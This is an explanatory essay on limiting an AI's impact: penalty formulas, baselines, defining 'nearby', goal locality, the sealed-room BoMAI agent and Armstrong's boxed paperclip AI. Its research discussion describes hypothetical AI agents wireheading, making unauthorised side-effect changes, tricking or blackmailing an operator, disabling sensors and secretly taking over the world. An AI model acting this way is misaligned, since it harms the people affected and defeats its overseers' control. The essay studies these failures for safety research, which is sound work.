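# Defining which effects count as nearby when limiting an AI's impact

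## Why a limit on an AI's impact needs a definition of "nearby"

A low-impact AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that carries out its task and leaves the rest of the world much as it would otherwise have been. The proposal comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the examples of an AI with the goal of filtering spam from an email account and one with the goal of curing a person's cancer. A weak AI will probably pursue such goals in the way its owners meant, but a very powerful one might shut down the internet to stop the spam, or kill the patient to destroy the cancer cells, because nothing in the stated goals counts against these plans.

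One remedy is to add the missing conditions to the goal, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone. The list has to grow with the AI's power, because new abilities bring new ways to do harm. Armstrong and Levinstein instead try to limit how much the AI changes at all, for good or ill. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the idea, describes the hope that this aim is easier to give an AI than the full range of human values. It uses a puzzle from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The AI must also do nothing else, which is the requirement that low-impact research addresses.

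Here, *impact* means the difference an AI's actions make to the world, relative to a stated comparison world called the *baseline*. A *side effect* is an impact that is not part of the AI's task.

AI agents already cause side effects in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since superseded), on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared the agent's changes with the list. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change that was not on the list, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% still contained an unauthorised change. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where any change made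 before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change. The test did not grade how much harm these changes caused.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, includes an instruction to minimise side effects, with examples such as buying tickets, deleting files and handing work to another agent. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents by evaluating the agents' behaviour. Earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score, built a penalty for side effects into the score, which requires someone to define impact.

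### The penalised score

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI this overall score:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, a number that rises as the AI does better at its assigned job. R measures the AI's impact. The Greek letter μ (mu) is a fixed factor that converts impact into units of task score, and the product μR is the *impact penalty*. The AI chooses the course of action it expects to give the highest U.

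The formula caps u at a level the AI should be able to approach without much difficulty, but it does not cap R. Suppose that u runs from 0 to 1, μ is 0.1, and doing nothing scores 0. Any plan with an R above 10 then scores below zero however well it does the job, so the AI would choose to do nothing. Without the cap on u, making enough paperclips could outweigh any amount of disruption.

R also needs a baseline, and Armstrong and Levinstein choose a world in which the AI never successfully turned on. They give that world a nonzero probability by imagining that the switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the futures it expects if the signal gets through with those it expects if the gas blocks it, and R grows with the difference between them.

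R could use other baselines, but Naiff and Goel find a fault in each of the three they examine. If R compares the world with its state when the AI started, every later change counts, including changes other people make, so the AI has a reason to prevent those changes. Comparing with a world in which the AI never acted removes that reason, but gives the AI a reason to reverse any change it has already made, even if the reversal does harm. The third baseline is a world in which the AI stops acting from now on, where a self-driving car entering a bend would crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a no-action scenario as a common choice in this literature, and the example at the end of this section uses one.

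μ is also hard to set. If it is very high, the AI does nothing, and if it is very low, the penalty hardly matters. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting high and lowering μ until the AI does something useful. They doubt that this is safe, because a million reductions might change nothing and the next might take the AI straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a milder form of this trade-off in experiments on language-model agents that do favours for one another. A penalty on favours that hurt an absent team cut the rate of such harm, in cases designed as traps, from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the same form of score, but replaces R with deviation from a cautious default and adjusts the multiplier from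 feedback.

### Why counting effects fails

A baseline and a value for μ still leave open what R should count. Counting everything in the world that ends up different because of the AI is a problem because, as Armstrong and Levinstein observe, everything an AI does or fails to do has some physical effect on all possible futures, and the effects compound with time. They spread through the *future light cone*, which is every place and time that a signal leaving here now could reach at light speed or slower. For example, saving a file moves electrons inside a computer, which changes their gravitational pull by a tiny amount. That change travels outward and very slightly alters everything in its path.

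If the light cone contains N things, R equals N for every action, because every action affects all of them. Two actions a and b then score u(a) − μN and u(b) − μN, and μN cancels when the AI compares them. The AI therefore ranks its options by u alone, as it would with no penalty. A plan that repairs one file and a plan that dismantles the internet receive the same penalty, and raising μ raises it equally for both. Idleness receives the same penalty too, because an idle AI still draws current and so differs from the switched-off baseline in N things. Designers could set R to zero for idleness, but then a large enough μ would always make idleness the best choice.

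This failure might not show up in testing. An AI with a crude model of the world may predict that its actions affect only a few things, so the count differs between plans and the penalty appears to work. A more capable successor with a better grasp of physics would get the same count, N, for every plan, and the penalty would no longer affect which plan it chose.

Measuring how much things change, rather than how many of them change, breaks the tie, but it requires a unit, and physical units rank harms badly. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's example of an AI that works out that its actions have unbalanced the Earth very slightly, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial compared with that shift.

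A usable R must therefore ignore most of an AI's effects or give them almost no weight, and it needs a principle for doing so. One candidate is locality, which lets the AI change what lies near its task and holds it to the baseline everywhere else. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an early version with a protected region of space and time, where the future should be roughly the same whatever the AI does. Designers can combine locality with other principles, such as counting only effects that the AI could have predicted.

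The main alternative to a distance is a hand-written list. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a side effect as a change, compared with doing nothing, to designated outside things such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties, if the agent cannot freely and instantly undo it. That seems workable where someone can name in advance everything worth protecting. But like a list of forbidden harms, it doesn't protect anything the writer forgot. The main reason for wanting a distance is that it applies to things nobody listed.

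### What a definition of "nearby" has to settle

Transport geographers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. They measure *accessibility*, which is how many jobs, shops or schools people can reach from a given place, allowing for the difficulty of getting there. *Measuring Accessibility* (Miller, 2020) lists what an analyst must define before calculating it: the difficulty of travel, the attractiveness of each destination, the differences between individual travellers, and the set of destinations to include. *Accessibility Measures for Analyses of Land-Use and Travelling with Geographical Information Systems* (Makrí and Folkesson) reports a similar list from a 1997 review by Handy and Niemeier, with the choice of origin added. For an AI, these lists reduce to four choices: the origin, the kind of distance, the edge and the weights.

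The point to measure from is obvious for a house but much less so for software. An AI agent may run in a data centre in one country, take instructions from a user in a second and edit a file stored in a third. Distance could reasonably be measured from any of these places, and a ten-kilometre limit would permit different effects depending on which one is chosen.

Miller mentions measuring distance in a straight line, along a rectangular street grid or by the shortest path through the actual network. For journeys other than walking, he prefers travel time to any of these. If a 5 km trip and a 10 km trip both take fifteen minutes, the two destinations are equally accessible, other things being equal. For software, the nearest equivalent may be the number of links an effect has to cross. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives some support to counting links. Agents made unauthorised changes in 22.1%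 of runs where the item they were handling belonged to a series, a thread or a similar structure, in 21.0% where related records were in another tool, and in 9.4% where the item stood largely alone. This is only an association, and linked records may offer more chances to overreach.

The boundary of "nearby" can be sharp or gradual. A cut-off counts only what lies inside a line as nearby, while a *decay function* gives things less weight the harder they are to reach. Miller says that Montreal, over 500 km away, is presumably irrelevant to access to jobs in Toronto, but that whether to include Hamilton, 70 km away, is a matter of judgement. Makrí and Folkesson found no clear method in the literature for choosing a cut-off, although the results can be very sensitive to it.

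Weights are necessary because the things within reach differ in importance. Transport studies mostly weight a destination by its size, such as the number of jobs in a district. For an AI, the number of people affected is a natural substitute, but it is crude, since a thousand people seeing a slightly different web page matters less than one person missing an operation. Naiff and Goel argue that any meaningful measure of impact depends on what humans care about. This makes limiting impact somewhat less appealing, since the original aim was to avoid spelling out human values. They also suggest that people may agree more readily on whether a change is large than on whether it is good. If so, the weights would be easier to settle than a full account of what people value.

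### Zones and budgets

A definition of "nearby" can support two kinds of limit. A *zone* is a set of places that the AI may change. It is one way to define the AI's *sphere of impact*, the set of all the things it may change, and enforcing it requires checking whether each change fell inside it. A *budget* is a total that the AI's impact may not exceed, wherever the impact falls, and enforcing it requires adding up the effects. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI suggests recording an agent's permissions in a form with a field for allowed tools, which works like a zone, and a field for maximum cost, which works like a budget.

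A zone does not limit how much the AI does inside it, and it forbids a trivial change just outside as strictly as a disaster. A budget permits effects at any distance if their total stays low. Several AIs that each keep within their budgets can also have a large impact together, a risk that Armstrong and Levinstein raise for low-impact AIs in general. The penalty μR is more like a budget than a zone. It forbids nothing, but if u is capped at 1 and μ is 0.1, an AI that could score 0 by doing nothing will never knowingly cause more than 10 units of R.

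The two kinds of limit treat distance in opposite ways. A zone lets the AI change things that are near but not things that are far away. A budget with a decay function counts changes to near things the most and changes to far things only a little, on the assumption that the AI's actions affect near things most strongly. That weighting is reasonable only if effects do weaken with distance. If the AI's actions damage a faraway hospital, for example, the budget will undercount the damage.

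### An invented example: the clinic's booking software

The following example and its numbers are invented. A small clinic uses an AI agent to maintain its booking software. The agent's task is to keep appointments running by repairing faults, adding time slots and sending reminders. The baseline is the world in which the clinic never switched the agent on. The agent's actions could affect four groups of people.

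| Group | Distance from the clinic | Steps from the booking software | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery next door | 20 metres | 6 | 20 |
| The clinic's patients | 5 km | 1 | 500 |
| A regional hospital's patients | 40 km | 2 | 50,000 |
| Users of a public code library | thousands of km | 2 | 5 million |

A step is one link between two computer systems, or between a system and the people who rely on it. The clinic's patients use the booking software, so they are one step from it. The software also sends referrals to the hospital's appointment system, which is one step away, and the hospital's patients are two steps away. The code library is a collection of ready-made code that the agent has permission to edit. The booking software and many other programs depend on it, so the library is one step from the booking software. Its users, counted here as the programmers who build their own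 software with it, are two steps away. They live all over the world, and a few may live on the same street as the clinic, so "thousands of km" is only a typical figure.

The bakery and the clinic share a wall but no computer system. The shortest route from the clinic to the twenty people who work or shop at the bakery runs through the clinic's payment provider, the clinic's bank, the clearing system between banks, the bakery's bank and the bakery's till. Personal contacts do not count as links here, so a patient who buys bread at the bakery does not shorten the route.

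The bakery is the nearest group when distance is measured in kilometres, and the library's users are the farthest. When distance is counted in steps, the clinic's patients are nearest and the bakery is farthest. The hospital's patients and the library's users are the same number of steps away, but there are a hundred times as many library users.

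## Whether a goal confined to one place keeps its effects there

Someone at the clinic could check whether the agent has met its goal by looking at the booking database, which shows whether patients can book, whether there are enough free slots and whether the reminders have gone out. The agent's effects can reach much further, because one bad edit to the code library would break software all over the world. Since a nearby goal doesn't guarantee nearby effects, designers can't just give the AI a goal in one place and expect the rest of the world to stay at the baseline. They also need to measure its impact.

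### How far away a goal is

Adam Shimi's post *Locality of goals* (2020) proposes a way to measure where a goal lies. Take a model of the world that includes the AI system, and draw the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains everything one would have to look at to check whether the system has met its goal. If that ball has radius r, then

locality ∝ 1/r

The goal "my sensor reaches the number 23" needs a ball of a few centimetres. Keeping a room at 23 °C needs a ball of a few metres, and preventing every cancer death in the world needs one that contains the whole Earth. If the model includes time, the ball extends in time too. For a robot, twitching as much as possible in the next second is a more local goal than twitching as much as possible for ever, although both goals concern only the robot's own body.

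A simple thermostat is close to the local end of the scale. Shimi borrows the example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that a thermostat has no concept of heat or a boiler. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its goal is about a sensor reading. The paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, is at the far end. Its goal covers every paperclip anywhere, now and in the future.

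A system whose goal concerns its own input may *wirehead*, which means producing the desired input directly and ignoring the state of the world that the input is supposed to measure. For example, a capable enough thermostat could heat its sensor with a match instead of heating the room. A system whose goal concerns the outside world is more likely to destroy things that its goal leaves out and to gather resources and power, which help with almost any large goal.

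### Objections to a single radius

A commenter on the post questions whether the radius is well defined, partly because it depends on who checks that the goal has been met. A person might confirm this by reading a memory cell 30 cm away, while the system itself has to consult another cell 200 miles away. The commenter argues that 200 miles is the figure relevant to safety, because the system will try to exert influence over that distance.

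The radius also depends on what happens to the world. A seemingly local goal such as "keep this room above 23 degrees" can have a large radius, because someone could move the room to the other side of the continent, or cut it into four pieces and send each to a different galaxy. The worst-case radius is often unlimited. The system can also move or split. If all its parts count as the system, it could place one next to each thing it needs to check, which would make every goal local. According to the reply, without extra rules excluding such cases, the scale would probably shrink to two values, with goals about the system's own inputs, outputs and internal state at about 1 and almost everything else at 0.

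A single radius also fails to distinguish how far away a region is from how large it is. A goal about one vase on the far side of a galaxy counts as exactly as local as a goal about the entire galaxy. This is a serious fault for limiting impact, because an AI might look after one distant vase while changing very little else.

The same reply suggests some repairs. One is to ask how far someone must look to know, with probability greater than p, that the system has met its goal. If the room will almost certainly stay where it is, a radius of a few metres is enough for p = 0.99, though no radius is enough for complete certainty. The measured distance then depends on the level of certainty the AI uses, which the reply treats as a separate safety question.

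Another repair measures locality by size. Everything relevant to the goal is covered with one or more balls, placed anywhere, each with a radius of at least a fixed length k. The balls are chosen so that their radii add up to as little as possible, and locality is 1 divided by that sum. If k is one metre, a goal about a small vase scores 1 wherever the vase is, and a goal about a galaxy scores almost 0. Because every ball has a minimum radius, a goal scattered over a thousand separate spots scores lower than a goal about one of them. But the measure ignores distance, so it cannot define "nearby" unless designers report distance as a second number, which the reply also considers.

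### The argument from local goals to local effects

Even a perfect measure of locality would only describe where to look to check the goal. To get from there to a limit on impact, a designer would need an argument like this one, where G is the region that the goal concerns:

1. Whether the AI has met its goal depends only on what happens in G.
2. The AI chooses its actions only by how well they serve that goal.
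3. It therefore gains nothing by changing anything outside G.
4. The AI does not change things when it gains nothing by changing them.
5. Its effects therefore stay inside G.

Step 3 does not follow from the two before it, because events outside G can affect what happens inside it. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) consider a reinforcement learner whose reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Its goal concerns a stream of numbers in one machine, which is about as local in space as a goal can be. But if the agent could take over the world and neutralise everyone able to interfere, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life, which would score higher than doing the task. Wireheading, the failure that Shimi expects from very local goals, can therefore give an agent a reason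 to have the largest possible impact.

Step 4 also fails, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines a *task* as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is clearly not a task. A harder case comes from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose Mickey sets a deadline of 1 p.m., and the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then and 0 otherwise.

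This goal seems to satisfy the definition. It concerns one cauldron, nothing after 1 p.m. counts, and the score cannot go above 1. But the broomstick maximises its *expected* score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the camera might be faulty or the broomstick's memory of what it saw might be wrong. In statistics, the rule against assigning complete certainty to such claims is called Cromwell's rule. Pouring another bucket of water makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, and so slightly raises the expected score.

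To use invented numbers, one plan might have a 0.99 probability of success, a plan that uses more water 0.999, and a plan that uses still more 0.9999. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the broomstick always prefers the plan with more effort, up to the most it can make. The floor lies outside G and doesn't affect the score, so the broomstick has no reason to avoid flooding it, even though it isn't trying to.

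A cap on the task score, like the one Armstrong and Levinstein place on u, therefore does not keep effects local by itself. An impact penalty could help, because the last gains in expected score are so small. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009, so if μ is 0.1, a plan that adds more than 0.009 to R for that gain lowers the total score. Whether the flood adds that much to R depends on how the designers define impact, and a local goal was supposed to spare them from having to define it.

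### Settling for enough certainty

Arbital describes another remedy, *satisficing*, in which the AI accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The broomstick might accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, so it can find a plan that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carry it out and stop. Capping the score did not achieve this, because the broomstick kept trying to make it more certain that the cauldron was full. When the required certainty is also limited, more effort no longer makes a plan count as better, and Arbital tentatively concludes that the goal now qualifies as a task.

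The remedy removes the reason to flood the workshop, but it doesn't rule out flooding. A plan that floods the whole room also meets the 0.95 threshold, and the rule provides no way to choose among acceptable plans. It also doesn't restrict what happens after the 1 p.m. deadline, so the broomstick could fill the cauldron on time and then destroy the world. Even if the AI's main goal is a proper task, one of its components might have an unlimited aim, such as making memory use as efficient as possible. Arbital treats the limit on certainty as a first step that would make it easier to add the safety features still missing, such as impact penalties.

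### The sealed-room agent

The most careful attempt to make the argument valid addresses the AI's reasons for acting outside G. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The work is divided into episodes, each with a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

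The agent tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward, so even taking over the world would not increase it. The goal is thus local in time as well as in space. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *unambitious*.

But the agent has to learn how its world works, and it might learn the wrong model. The computer stores each reward in its memory, which someone could alter later. If nobody has ever done so, the hypothesis "my reward is what the operator gave" and the hypothesis "my reward is what the computer has stored" fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent that believed the second would have a reason to influence the outside world, for example by tricking the operator into starting a process there that would eventually change the stored number. Cohen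 and colleagues conclude more generally that a diagram with safe-looking causes and effects does not prove that an agent in that position will behave safely.

The proposed solution makes the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. Other things being equal, a hypothesis that needs s units of this memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^s, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, three extra units cut the weight by a factor of 1,000. Predicting rewards that depend on later tampering takes more memory during the episode, because the agent has to work out then what will happen outside. It can predict the operator's choices without doing this, by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens and catching up between episodes, when there is no limit on memory. The proof shows that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a hypothesis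 under which influencing the outside world brings it no reward in the current episode, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

### What the result assumes

The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true description of the world. In practice, the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives, so nobody could run it. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers can carry the agent's safety features over to practical systems, as happened with earlier theoretical designs for intelligent agents.

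It also requires every sufficiently accurate hypothesis with an outside incentive to need more memory than the true one. There is little evidence for this. Cohen and colleagues looked at successful programs for ten simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole or walking on two legs. They used the width of each program's neural network as a rough measure of memory and the number of variables describing the problem as a measure of its size. Widths ranged from 8 to 24 for problems with two to four variables and were 400 and 1,600 for two problems with 24 variables each. Larger problems tended to need larger networks, but the fourfold gap between two problems of equal size suggests that network width also depends on other things. A more direct test would compare a problem with a larger one that contains it, but they found no existing data of that kind.

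The room must block every way of sending information, and the computer must be free of tampering. The 2019 design puts the operator in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. Cohen and colleagues assume that information can travel only by light, matter, waves through matter or gravitational waves, and that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with their body and clothes or control particles that pass through glass. Even under these assumptions, they argue only that builders could keep the information escaping during an episode below a chosen limit. They put the cost within the budget of a nation or a large company.

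The guarantee applies only eventually, with no date by which the agent becomes safe. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it understands enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans about it.

If all these assumptions hold, the agent has no reason to seek or avoid effects outside the room. The agent is useful because the operator eventually leaves with its answers. It earns reward by convincing the operator, so its answers only have to seem correct to the operator. A convincing but faulty cancer treatment could hurt many patients without changing the agent's reward. Cohen and colleagues do not regard such deception as dangerous, because operators who discover a fault can try again, for example by asking the agent in a later episode for the best case against its own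 proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by doing nothing once outside, but this defence works only against harm the operator can foresee.

The clinic's agent couldn't work in a sealed room. It does its job by sending reminders and repairing software that people are using, so its actions have to reach the outside world before anyone can tell how well it did.

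## Physical distance as the boundary

Designers who can't seal an AI in a room can still draw a line around it and penalise whatever it changes outside that line. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the low-impact proposal, gives an exact version of this idea in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, using a deliberately unrealistic example. An AI in a box has the job of building a paperclip. An hour after the start, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box, which is surrounded by a large, churning cloud of antimatter gas. The cloud scrambles the small traces of what happened inside, so that nobody can use them to predict anything later. It isn't meant to contain the AI, which Armstrong assumes could easily get out and spread across the universe if that served its goals.

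### The protected region

The post calls the protected part of space and time F, and offers three ways of drawing it:

- everything that happens two hours or more after the start, by a clock at rest relative to the box
- everything that a freely drifting traveller could reach from the start of the experiment with more than two hours showing on the traveller's own clock
- the whole universe, except the box and its cloud while the experiment lasts

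The version with a clock at rest sets a boundary in time. It protects every place, including the spot where the box stood, but only after two hours.

The version with a traveller's clock allows for relativity. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much time separates two events, but they agree on what a clock carried from one event to the other would show, which physicists call *proper time*. Far from any heavy mass, a clock that drifts for t hours to a place d light-hours away shows √(t² − d²) hours. At a place ten light-hours from the box, protection therefore begins about 10.2 hours after the start, 12 minutes after light from the box could first arrive.

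The version that leaves out the box and its cloud defines "nearby" by physical distance. If the cloud extends r metres from the box and the experiment lasts T hours, an event is in F when it happens more than r metres from the box or more than T hours after the start.

To measure the AI's effect on F, Armstrong splits the AI into two. A "master" AI can only write a program. After 30 minutes, a random process X gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. If X is 1, the program runs on a "disciple" AI that has tools, and if X is 0, nothing happens. For each possible future w of the region F, the penalty is

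R(w) = |P(w | X = 1) − P(w | X = 0)|

The two terms are the probabilities the master AI assigns to w if its program runs and if it doesn't. The total penalty R adds up these differences over every w, with weights the designers choose.

As an invented example, suppose that F has only two possible futures, an ordinary one and one full of paperclip factories. Every weight is 1, and the task score is 1 if there is at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise. The factories are certain if a program that takes over the world runs, and impossible if it doesn't. Each future's probability changes by 1, so R is 2 and the overall score is at most −1. A program that builds one paperclip for the bomb to destroy changes neither probability. Its R is 0, so it scores higher than both the takeover and doing nothing.

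This relies on the AI being unable to predict effects through the chaos in the cloud. If it can predict slightly more than the designers expected, R rises for every program that does anything, and doing nothing becomes more attractive. Armstrong regards this as a safety feature, because an AI that is cleverer than expected tends to fail by doing nothing.

### Gaps in the border

The AI is not penalized for what it does outside F, so commenters on the post looked for places that F did not cover. One suggested that the AI might copy the universe and turn the copy into paperclips, since F covered only the original. In reply, Armstrong added an explicit assumption that the AI obeys the known laws of physics, and conceded that the approach fails if the AI can break them.

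The same commenter noted that a fast enough traveller can reach distant places while almost no time passes on the traveller's own clock, which might let the AI push the border outwards indefinitely. Armstrong answered that a point belongs to F if a long enough path reaches it, even if a quicker path does too.

A more serious objection was that people could learn that the AI had built a paperclip and might do more AI research as a result, which would change F. The disciple would then have a reason to disable any sensors in the cloud, or to wait until the last few seconds to build the paperclip.

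Another commenter described a worse case, a "cover-up AI" that builds the paperclip and then carefully takes over the universe so that nobody finds out about either. Giving R more weight makes the AI less likely to attempt a cover-up, but also less likely to build a paperclip honestly.

Armstrong replied that R depends on what the AI can tell apart, regardless of what humans notice. The AI can tell whether it has programmed a secret takeover, so R should penalize a secret takeover as much as an open one. The commenter answered that this depends on how R adds up the differences, and that an AI could accept a known difference if the total stayed below 1. Someone else pointed out that R should still penalize an unseen paperclip far less than either takeover.

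Armstrong seems to have the stronger argument as long as no one sees the paperclip, which the post assumes. But that assumption makes the AI useless because, as another commenter observed, the cloud would destroy the paperclip before anyone could use it. Armstrong leaves the problem of getting useful work out of the AI for later.

Armstrong and Levinstein concede that low impact may be impossible once people know that the AI has done something. That knowledge alone might affect economic policy or the future of AI, in which case no penalty weight μ would make the AI both useful and safe. They suggest exempting the AI's message, O, from the penalty, R. If the AI is off, another system sends a random message in its place, and R is calculated by comparing worlds in which the same message was sent. The AI then gains nothing by hiding the message, but the penalty doesn't make the message itself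 safe.

### Chaos and predictability

Small physical disturbances cross every border even when no news does, as the light-cone objection implies, and some of them grow in a chaotic system. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in Physics Today, recounts the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1969 proposal that some fluids follow exact laws but no observation could distinguish them from random ones.

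Scientists disagree about how small a disturbance can be and still matter. *Butterfly effects*, in Physics Today, argues that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction damps out such a small movement. But an AI's work can disturb the air far more than a butterfly does, for example by sending out a delivery van ten minutes early.

Armstrong and Levinstein respond by counting only the differences that someone could predict in advance. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't count it as high impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close.

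For illustration, the AI might estimate that Alice has a 50.0% chance of winning if it serves biscuits and a 50.1% chance if it serves apricots. The choice of breakfast then changes her estimated chance by 0.001, even if it turns out to decide the election. Tampering with the ballots might raise her chance from 50% to 99%, a change of 0.49.

The border now depends on how well the AI predicts, and forecasters keep improving. Weather researchers have long put the limit for a single detailed forecast at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model, GraphCast, until its forecasts matched the weather recorded in 2020. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. The method requires knowing the outcome beforehand, and nobody has shown how to find such starting conditions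 in real time. Still, the result suggests that some weather now treated as unpredictable may become predictable.

An AI that could predict the voter's reaction to apricots would have to count the election as part of its impact. It might also have new reasons to interfere. If it foresaw that an email it had already sent would lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a storm in Florida, it could lower R by preventing the storm.

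More detail does not always improve prediction, however. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four versions of the AI weather model Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 1 to 24 hours. With 24-hour steps, tiny disturbances grew slowly and the forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, these disturbances grew much faster and the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI weather models forecast large-scale weather well partly because their training data leave out small, fast processes. A predictor that ignores fine detail can therefore predict large changes well while giving almost no weight to a sneeze or a breakfast, which is roughly what an impact penalty needs.

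### Watching variables far from the task

Armstrong and Levinstein build this loss of detail into the penalty through *coarse-graining*, which means treating two worlds as the same if they agree on a chosen list of measurements. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for the full set of readings, the penalty is

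R = max |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | not X)|

Here X means that the AI was switched on, and the maximum runs over every possible set of readings v. Nobody has to take the measurements, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself.

The list has to be long and varied enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing something on it. Armstrong and Levinstein think that this would take millions of variables, if not billions. The list must also exclude anything too closely tied to whether the AI is on. For example, the AI's own electricity use would reveal that it is on, but the whole county's might not. A very powerful AI could take control of the world and set every variable to its expected value, so the penalty has to deter it before it becomes that powerful.

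Because R is the largest single difference, it can be tiny even when the AI changes a great deal, if there are many possible sets of readings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are a million equally likely sets without the AI and a million entirely different ones with it. The probability of each set changes by only one in a million, so R is 0.000001, even though the two futures share no set of readings. Adding the differences, as Armstrong's post does, gives 2. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their formula could also work.

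Remote variables are also better suited to detecting a takeover than ordinary harm. If the clinic's agent cancelled a hundred operations at the regional hospital, measurements of the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation of Io would not reveal it. Someone would have to add the hospital's operations to the list, which brings back the problem of naming in advance everything worth protecting.

### Where distance is a good guide

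Physical distance works best as a boundary for effects that have to travel through space and weaken on the way. In open air, the sound of a machine spreads over a larger area as it travels, so doubling the distance cuts its intensity to about a quarter. For a robot that cleans floors or sprays a field, most of what could go wrong would happen within a fixed radius. This boundary is also easy to check, because it only requires knowing a position and measuring a distance.

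Geographers have a general rule of this kind. Tobler (1970), in *A Computer Movie Simulating Urban Growth in the Detroit Region*, started from the premise that everything is connected, so the growth of Ann Arbor in the 1930s depended on the populations of Vancouver, Singapore, Cape Town and everywhere else. To avoid the roughly 16,000 variables this would have required, Tobler invoked what he called the first law of geography, which adds that "near things are more related than distant things".

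Tobler's model divided the region into cells 1.5 miles wide and predicted each cell's population from a square of 25 cells around it. He admitted that the model ignored most of the world, and suspected that the square might have been too small. In his made-up example, 0.05 of an average inhabitant moves to California in ten years. UCGIS's *Waldo R. Tobler*, a profile of the geographer, describes his first law of geography as a somewhat offhand comment. The law is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't give a radius, and it has exceptions. For example, the arrival times of epidemics follow geographic distance only weakly.

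### A measured radius

An experiment in rural Kenya shows what it takes to measure a radius. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in a study area of 653 villages. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) examines how far the effects reached beyond the people who received the money.

They randomly assigned groups of neighbouring villages to a high or a low level of payments. They then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in the high groups and one-third in the low groups to receive money. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof qualified. How much money arrived near a household therefore depended largely on chance, so the researchers could compare households with a lot of money nearby to households with little.

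They had no prior idea of the right distance, so they chose it from the data. They fitted one model that counted only payments within 2 km, then added rings 2 km wide until they reached 20 km. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit to the data and penalises each extra term. The 2 km model scored best for almost every outcome.

Using that radius, Egger and colleagues estimated that households given no money were spending 13% more a year and a half after the payments began. Each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50, while prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Short distances make sense here because more than 80% of households walked to their usual market, which was about half an hour away.

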